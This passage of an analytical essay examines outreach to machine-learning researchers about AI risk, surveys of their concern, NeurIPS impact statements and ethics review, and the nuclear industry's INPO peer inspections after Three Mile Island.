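About three-quarters had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. When Gates asked about working on alignment, 13 of 55 were potentially interested. Nearly all 13 said they would need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the interested share of all 97 was probably lower.

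Five to six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who took part in the follow-up, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. If these are percentages of the 82, they represent about 42 and 12 people. If everyone else in the original group of 97 is counted as unaffected, the figures fall to about 43% and 12%.

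This reply rate is the study's greatest strength, and is far higher than that of the biosecurity follow-up at American national laboratories. The answers came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the excitement that followed cannot explain them. But Gates had no comparison group, and AI's rapid progress that year may explain some of the answers. The results are self-reported, and people were answering the person who had interviewed them. "New actions" can mean anything from reading a paper to redirecting a project.

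Gates found that stated willingness to work on alignment poorly predicted what people did next. None of those who later reported a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in such work. Whether people said they had changed their minds about anything was a better predictor. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had. Those 24 were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later, and none of those who answered no reported a new action afterwards. The numbers are small, and Gates again tended not to ask people who seemed unpersuaded or frustrated.

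On Kirkpatrick's scale, Gates has fairly good evidence about attitudes and weaker evidence about behaviour. But if a single conversation leads one researcher in eight to do something differently, that is a better result than any shown for the biosecurity seminars. Also, because the researchers were selected at random, most of them had not sought the subject out.

### Which texts researchers liked

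Conversation takes time, so Gates and colleagues also tested materials that researchers could read or watch instead. In the pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 randomly selected authors from machine-learning conferences went through eight introductions to AI safety, about three and a half hours of text and video. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was.

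The participants preferred technical pieces that machine-learning researchers had written for one another. Their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts *More Is Different for AI*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering and a philosophical approach. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems and asks which will get worse, while the philosophical approach uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. The participants were more comfortable with the engineering approach. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, and the next lowest to an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Both are popular among effective altruists. Participants commonly complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative,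 dwelt on fear and existential risk, and lacked empirical evidence.

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Everyone received the materials in the same order and could see who had written them. Gates's own talk about the interviews was one of the eight, and came second. When people rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt's averaged 5.7 out of 7 and Gates's 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce. The preference for technical writing over philosophy is more believable because the written comments support it.

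The study also did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind, and people can like a text without being persuaded by it. One reader of the results suggested that the popular pieces were less direct about extinction, and that gentle introductions might lead people into work that does little to prevent it. Another objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work. This criticism is fair, because if researchers distrust the arguments for lack of evidence, clearer writing will help less than better evidence.

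### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose, a small nonprofit, tried to make such conversations routine. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of participants had only one. Staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, explained how research on them related to the participant's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training. They could also put participants in touch with one of 41 expert advisers. Of the participants, 114 set goals that Arkose would later check.

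In its closing announcement, Arkose reported that 78% of these professionals said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. A footnote explains that the figure covers only the 52% who returned a feedback form. An earlier appeal for money by Arkose put the share at 79%, and the difference does not matter much. If 52% answered and 79% of them reported acceleration, then

0.52 × 0.79 ≈ 0.41,

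so about 41% of all participants reported an effect, or roughly 128 of the 311. The other 48% said nothing. Some of them may have found the call useful and forgotten the form, so the true share could be anywhere from 41% to about 89%, even if everyone who answered was accurate. Gates's results barely depend on how one treats the people who did not reply, but Arkose's depend on it heavily.

Arkose also sent the form straight after the call, when people could report enthusiasm or a plan but had hardly had time to act. It sent another form six months later and said the responses showed people taking a variety of concrete steps, but it published few details for privacy reasons.

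Participants were also self-selected. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. Such emails to conference authors led to 179 of the calls, and the other 132 people came by other routes. Someone who accepts a call about AI safety from an unknown organisation may already have been moving in that direction. "Accelerated" is a modest claim that allows for this. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor's involvement forward by one to three months.

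In 2025 Arkose asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders told it that it had come close to their standard. It closed after a year of applying to all the main funders of such work, and the calls ended when the grants did, as the biosecurity seminars had. Arkose said that the funders had given it little or no explanation. It guessed that they feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off the subject.

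### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of how far the concern has spread. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries a single open question, then sorted 3,718 answers by hand. AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents left after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

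| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Say whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Rate their knowledge of the term "instrumental convergence" | 21% knew it well or fairly well |
| University College London (Karanam) | Say in their own words what worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
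| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | Median 10%, average 18.3% |

A single researcher could contribute to all four results. She might think there is a one in ten chance that AI will end in catastrophe and agree that her colleagues should be concerned, yet never have heard the technical term. If someone asked what worried her most, she might say misinformation, because she sees it every day.

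People asked an open question about their greatest worry may leave out other dangers they take seriously. Even the most common answer in the University College London survey, malicious use, came from only 10.6% of respondents, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The category for existential risk, at 3.4%, is also narrow. Another 4.0% worried about aligning and controlling AI, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about people losing power to it. Together, these four categories cover at most about 10% of respondents, since one answer could count in several categories. Karanam is right that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but this doesn't show that they consider the risk negligible, because nobody asked them whether they do.

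AI Impacts, by contrast, asks every respondent for the probability that AI will cause, in the wording of its *FAQ*, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question adds a limit of 100 years, and another specifies that humans lose control of AI. The median answers to the three versions were 5% or 10% in 2023. In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts concedes that it cannot tell how much of that probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

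Agreeing with Field's statement that researchers "should be concerned" commits respondents to the least. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent if a respondent thinks a risk deserves attention but gets too much of it.

Specialists use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea behind the argument about instrumental incentives, which Gates had put to researchers in plain words. Field's abstract says that 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that this group knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many researchers evidently accept the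 idea without being familiar with the term.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Worry may also lead people to read more about the risks. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally know the vocabulary and share the concern.

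Field also ran an experiment that bears on this explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. The passages included a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

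It is still a useful check on Gates's result, because Field compared people's answers before and after, whereas Gates asked them whether they had changed. A long conversation in which someone answers a researcher's particular objections may persuade far better than a page of text. People may also overestimate how much a pleasant conversation affected them. An experiment could separate these two explanations by randomly offering researchers either a call or an unrelated interview, then comparing their later work.

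Small differences in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. In a study by Karger and colleagues that AI Impacts discusses, another group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when it was shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "one in so many". AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, this extreme result has appeared only once, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

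The same probability can also describe very different events. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10%, unless developers add more safeguards. The study defined catastrophic harm as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. AI Impacts' median was also 10%, but for the end of humanity, a far more severe outcome than a $100 billion loss.

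The surveys also differ in whom they reached. AI Impacts invites every author it can contact, pays for responses and does not mention risk in the invitation. Its response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, compared with what it says was 4% for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, apparently the University College London one. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison, but it also offers a good test of its own sample for bias. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group, so committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

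These results allow a rough check on what a decade of advocacy achieved. In 2016 the median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. It was still 5% in autumn 2023, after the Asilomar principles, that year's statement and thousands of signatures. By December 2024, the median on the question about extinction or disempowerment had reached 10%. Many new people had joined the field, so a stable median does not prove that nobody changed their mind. The later rise came as AI systems improved rapidly and researchers brought forward their forecasts of when machines could do everything. Progress in the technology probably did more to raise concern than letters or calls.

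Questions about policy produce stronger majorities. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, found that a strong majority wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could support this because of concerns other than extinction, such as jobs or misinformation. Neither result shows what respondents would give up in their own work.

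### Does the concern distract from present harms?

Some critics think all this effort has drawn attention to the wrong problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that focusing on speculative futures distracts from the research and regulation needed to address existing harms, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in 2023, adding that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

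Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and argued that a technology that could kill everyone should be safer than that. People who want to set the risk aside must therefore be extremely sure that the disaster won't happen. He also saw no reason to choose between the two kinds of harm, since governments have to regulate both.

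His principle is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't determine how much money or attention the subject should get. Taken alone, it would also justify investigating any imagined disaster with enough victims. Price answers that we should listen to experts, and he points to the eminent scientists who share the concern. This explains why the founders of the Cambridge centre cared so much about their advisory board.

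Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is less willing to rely on expert warnings. She told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, questioned one proposed route to extinction. He said making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and a single mistake would probably ruin it. Outreach needs to answer objections like this because they concern a specific step that specialists can examine.

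Existential risk does not seem to have distracted researchers from other dangers, since many of them named misuse, misinformation and jobs as their main worries in the University College London survey. It may still have taken up a disproportionate share of funding, press coverage or politicians' time, which surveys of researchers cannot measure.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes ending the rivalry by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the same field as work on catastrophes, and funders and officials would judge each project on its merits. The researchers Gates met, who wanted problems close to their existing work, might find such a field easier to join. But a company could point to a large safety programme even if little of it dealt with catastrophic risk.

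## What happened when NeurIPS required impact statements

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most prestigious annual meetings in AI, told everyone who submitted a paper to write about the effects of their work on society. Because a conference decides which papers to accept, it can put a question to everyone who submits one, while letters and one-to-one calls reach researchers who are willing to take part. NeurIPS received over 9,400 full papers that year, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, and submissions had been growing by roughly 40% a year.

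### What authors had to write, and why

The organisers asked for a section on each paper's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. They reasoned that the field now affected society so much that authors should think about misuse and failure as well as useful products. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the section did not apply to them. The section did not count towards the page limit.

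In Baum's terms, a submission rule is an extrinsic measure, but much of the hoped-for benefit was intrinsic. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, argued that researchers know their own methods best and can foresee uses and technical failures that outsiders would miss. Early notice would let other researchers look for a remedy and let policymakers act before the harm occurred. If many authors described the same risk, officials would know that the field agreed about it. Prunkl and colleagues also hoped that writing impact statements regularly would produce a generation of researchers who chose their projects with society in mind. Such a change in practice would be the hardest of these benefits to check.

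NeurIPS introduced an ethics review at the same time. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers passed it to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers sent to the advisers, the organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021. But the organisers, in their report on 2020, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), attribute four rejections to "ethical considerations". The two accounts may describe different rules, because a weak impact statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but the research it described apparently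 could.

### What the 2020 statements contained

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted statements longer than 60 words as attempts to answer and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. The other 90% included papers with statements of only a sentence or two.

Half the statements had 138 words or fewer, and about four-fifths were longer than 60 words. At most roughly four-fifths of authors wrote anything substantial, because a long statement can consist entirely of praise for the method.

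Theoretical papers differed sharply from applied ones:

| Main subject of paper | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement, although the organisers had told them they did not have to. Among the applied papers, statements in computer vision, a field that includes face recognition, averaged only 166 words. Those in language papers averaged 223 words after Ashurst and colleagues excluded the longest statement of all, which ran to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. That statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis, which few other research teams could have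 spared people to do.

Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions healthcare may be implying a benefit without using any such word. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues had closely read a sample of 300 statements and also found, according to Ashurst and colleagues' summary, that some authors left out negative effects, declared that there were none, or mentioned them only briefly.

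The harms they discussed were mostly familiar. In Nanayakkara's sample, 24% of statements dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, and 19% with privacy. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results) came up in 10% each, and labour in 6%. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times, but "safety" may well refer to ordinary hazards, such as a robot bumping into people. These figures do not show how often statements mentioned catastrophic harm. The rate was probably low, because a common worry would have appeared among the themes, and surveys of the same researchers find that few name extinction unprompted.

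For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors about their impact statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had asked someone outside the team for help.

### The change to a checklist

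NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs introduced a checklist that covered limitations, code and data as well as social effects. Authors had to complete it, including an item on whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts, but they could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. Any discussion of impacts now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Authors could use the extra page for another experiment instead.

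Many authors stopped writing about impacts. Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. To check the search, they read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of impacts. With so small a sample, the search could still have missed discussions in as many as one in five of the 1,566. Even then, fewer than half of all papers would have discussed impacts, compared with 90% the year before.

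Some authors may have considered the question and answered it only in the checklist, which they could leave out of the published version. People may also have learned something in 2020 that they did not write down again in 2021. But a year of compulsory statements had not made writing them a general habit, and most authors stopped as soon as the statements were optional and took up space.

Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements. Although NeurIPS now asked specifically about harm, 36% focused on benefits, some of them exclusively. In 14%, the authors blamed possible harm on malicious users, often implying that they themselves could do little about it. The same few misuses kept recurring, ranging in severity from fake news and surveillance to the development of biochemical weapons. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and the authors had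 implemented one in just five cases.

### Was it a box-ticking exercise?

Critics call impact statements box-ticking because authors add a paragraph about ethics after they have made every decision that matters. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) supported the statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Prunkl and colleagues also took the risk seriously, noting that the British research funder UKRI had abolished a separate impact section in its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

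Some statements read only "Not applicable", and many authors spent an hour or less on theirs, which supports this criticism. But a short answer is sometimes the right one, since someone who proves a result about an abstract algorithm may have little useful to say. Some surveyed authors who favoured the requirement said the most valuable part was thinking through their work's impact. For them the requirement was more than a formality, though people who already favour a rule are likely to say so.

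A related objection is that computer scientists lack the training to predict social effects. Prunkl and colleagues compare this to asking an ethicist whether a computer could feasibly carry out a definition of fairness. They also describe an earlier trial in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Very few listed environmental effects and none listed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth".

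Prunkl and colleagues reply that conferences can provide worked examples, training and access to specialists. The nanoscience trial offers modest evidence that such help works, because the applicants who dealt with larger effects had involved people from other disciplines. But scientists who seek out such colleagues were probably more interested in those effects from the start. Such help would also do less for research on general methods, which other people may use in ways no specialist can foresee. Much of the research that bears on catastrophic risk from AI is on general methods.

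Another criticism is that authors faced almost no consequences for a poor answer. Ashurst and colleagues accept this, although Ashurst had helped write both Prunkl's paper and a guide for authors. They conclude that the process in many ways encouraged minimal engagement. Prunkl and colleagues had suggested awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging researchers to cite them, and possibly rejecting papers with unsatisfactory ones.

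Rejection is the strongest of these incentives but could backfire. Authors who expect to be punished for describing a serious danger have a reason to describe a trivial one instead, which a company's lawyers may prefer anyway. The 2021 chairs therefore promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harm. This protects honest authors but gives careless ones little reason to improve. A conference could avoid the problem by penalising authors for missing or thoughtless answers but not for the severity of the dangers they describe, though its reviewers would have to agree on what counts as thoughtful.

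Ashurst and colleagues think one year, with little guidance, was too short to judge what such requirements can achieve. That is fair about the quality of the statements, because authors had few examples to follow in 2020. But more practice would not have fixed the incentives, and making the discussion optional weakened them.

### Did authors choose different research?

The studies by Ashurst's and Liu's groups cannot answer this, because a finished paper doesn't record the projects its authors decided against. The time authors spent on a statement doesn't answer it either. The closest evidence is the five papers in which authors had acted to reduce a harm, but they might have done so without the requirement.

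The requirement also came too late to change the paper much, because researchers write for a conference after they have done the research. iGEM's student teams, by contrast, complete their safety forms during the project. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) makes this criticism of conference rules and describes an earlier review at Stanford University. AI researchers who apply for funding there must identify any risks to society and explain how the design of their research will reduce them (Srikumar 2022, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*). Applicants can still change their plans at that stage, and they have a reason to because their funding depends on it.

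The clearest changes in practice at NeurIPS came from the ethics review. In 2021 the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, even those with weak technical reviews. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers wanted to educate authors rather than police them, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). Ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion, but they sometimes asked for another dataset, further experiments or limits on who could obtain the code.

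The organisers made acceptance conditional on changes for eight papers, and eventually accepted all eight. Their authors altered work they had already completed, which is a real if small effect. The organisers rejected one paper from the main part of the conference because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The common problems were privacy, consent, fake images and the use of datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

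Whether a paper was flagged for ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it raised an ethical issue. If reviewers often disagree about consent and surveillance, they will probably find it even harder to agree about a remote chance of catastrophe.

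Reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, but the share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77% (NeurIPS, 2023). Either more careful authors or less attentive reviewers could explain the decline.

NeurIPS could learn more by running a randomised experiment on impact statements, as it already does on its review process. It could require statements from a random half of authors, then compare the projects the two groups took up over the next few years. Co-authors would have to be assigned to the same group, but the result would be direct evidence on whether writing about consequences affects what people choose to study.

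### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist and tells them to consider potential negative effects on society. They do not have to write a separate section about these effects, and any discussion of them must fit within the nine-page limit. NeurIPS (2026) also called for ethics reviewers in a May newsletter, so ethics review continues as well.

A code of ethics, first published in 2023, now supports the checklist. Under the code, authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, and they may not do research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties for breaking the code include withdrawal of a published paper and sanctions at future conferences. These are much harsher than anything an author risked by writing a careless impact statement in 2020.

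The code names eight areas of concern, including safety, security, surveillance and discrimination. Its wording on safety is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but it does not mention people losing control of an AI system. An author who has never thought of that possibility could read the whole list without encountering it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has kept a separate impact statement. In its 2025 ethics guidance, ICML told authors to address any use of copyrighted material there. ICML's 2026 instructions limit the main body of a paper to eight pages, and according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*, impact statements don't count toward that limit. If that summary is right, ICML authors can discuss harm without giving up space for their results, as NeurIPS authors could in 2020.

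## How the US nuclear industry began inspecting itself after Three Mile Island

Since the early 1980s, the companies that run America's nuclear power plants have regularly let engineers from other companies watch their staff at work. The plant gets a grade at the end of each visit. The companies agreed to these inspections after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of them all. The inspections are far more intrusive than peer review at NeurIPS, where reviewers see research only once it is finished.

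### What the presidential commission found

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity got out. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, reports that several studies found a negligible effect on the physical health of workers and people nearby, though the accident demoralised them.

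President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. The commission learned that a similar incident had taken place in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. It criticised the manufacturer, Three Mile Island's owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, for failing to gather, analyse or act on information like this.

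According to MIT Technology Review, Kemeny later recalled a witness who ran operator training for a manufacturer. The improvement the man was proudest of was banning engineers from teaching operators, because they could not explain things clearly. Kemeny called what the commission had uncovered one of the most horrendous "people problems" its members had ever met. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote in *A Warning* that no amount of technical "fixes" would cure it. The commission expected little to change if the same organisations made the improvements with the same attitudes as before.

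### Why competitors agreed to inspect one another

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, largely out of self-interest, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. A utility could not protect itself just by running its own plant well, so it had a motive to care how other utilities ran theirs.

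Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator also owes extra premiums if the costs of a major accident at any plant exceed that plant's private insurance. In a blog post on insurance for AI, Reddy argues that this gave each operator a financial stake in the safety of all the others.

### From the visit to the chief executive

In an evaluation, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site works and going through its data. The team then reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with what they will do about the weaknesses, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The visitors from other plants do the same jobs at home, so they are harder to fool than outsiders and harder to dismiss as people who don't understand the work, and they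 also take ideas back with them.

INPO then grades the plant. In the 1980s the grades ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, so a plant manager cannot withhold bad news from headquarters.

INPO also ranks the plants from best to worst in a closed session for chief executives at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb. Claims Journal (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory, and that executives had to answer for plants that performed poorly. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two reactors, but less so about two of its coal-fired units. INPO keeps the evaluations and rankings from the public, which probably makes inspectors and plant staff more candid, but outsiders cannot check the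 grades.

A poor grade can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together, insures their plants against damage. In the 1980s, it required at least one utility to send it every INPO evaluation as a condition of insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Baum would call the premium an extrinsic measure, whereas embarrassment in front of colleagues works only on executives who care what those colleagues think.

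INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can, and a utility that ignores its peers knows that the regulator may act next. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated part of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Rees tells the story of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a private letter to a committee of the utility's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, and it became public.

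In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive. It returned early, in December 1985, and put the plant in the lowest category. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says this evaluation identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent another letter about it. Pate then visited Philadelphia to discuss an operating error that staff should have learned to avoid from other plants' mistakes.

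The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was no more successful. By its own account, it had fined the plant three times in 1983 and 1984, and in November 1986 its chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. That same month INPO reported some progress and improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's investigation later produced allegations that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The problem was exposed by six General Electric engineers whom the company had put on the shifts to make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC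 after telling the company's managers had achieved nothing. Teams from INPO, the industry's own inspection body, had not exposed it, because they came for two weeks by appointment and saw operators on their best behaviour.

INPO mattered more after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the trouble on the plant's operators and dismissed or moved many of them. At the company's request, INPO had assembled a panel of five people from the industry, who objected that headquarters was refusing to admit its own part. In August, Pate warned the board's committee that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC but that any changes were unlikely to last. In September, INPO put the plant back in category 5.

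In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for it. In a separate letter, INPO asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Austin forwarded Pate's letter on 29 January with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Five days later he resigned as the company's president, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). According to the NRC, the company's restart plan listed inadequate leadership and management as the first root cause of the decline.

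INPO had therefore recognised the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. Its private warnings carried more weight once the reactors were idle and the regulator would not let them restart. The board might have replaced its managers anyway after ten months without power from the plant. But the NRC's order alone had mainly led the company to remove operators, and it was the industry's own experts who insisted that responsibility lay higher up.

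### Did the plants become safer?

By most measures, American nuclear plants became safer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven scrams, or unplanned automatic shutdowns. By 2000 most reactors went a whole year without one. A scram shows that a safety system worked, but frequent scrams suggest that equipment or people keep failing. The combined radiation dose of a plant's workers also fell, from nearly 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to around 120 in 2000 (a person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person). These are better measures than a count of major accidents, which are too rare to reveal a trend.

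It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because all the nuclear utilities joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. Camacho describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a model can isolate INPO's influence only by making assumptions about the other influences.

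Stricter regulation is the most serious rival explanation. The NRC reorganised itself after the accident and ordered changes to equipment, procedures and operator training just as INPO was starting its visits. The Peach Bottom case suggests the NRC and INPO worked better together than apart, so dividing the credit between them is somewhat artificial.

Better equipment also played a part. Utilities replaced components that had needlessly tripped reactors, and controlled the chemistry of the cooling water so that less radioactive material built up in the pipes. But a plant has to hear about a better component before it can buy one, and INPO exists partly to spread such news. The dose figures also slightly overstate the industry's improvement, because many workers in the early 1980s received radiation while installing changes that the NRC had ordered, and some of the later fall reflects the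 end of that work.

The profit motive explains less of the early improvement. Most of the fall in scrams had happened by the early 1990s. Only from the late 1990s did many states let power companies sell electricity at market prices, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety worsened at reactors whose owners began selling at market prices, and some measures improved. Even before these reforms, a closed plant cost a utility money because the utility had to get its electricity elsewhere. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

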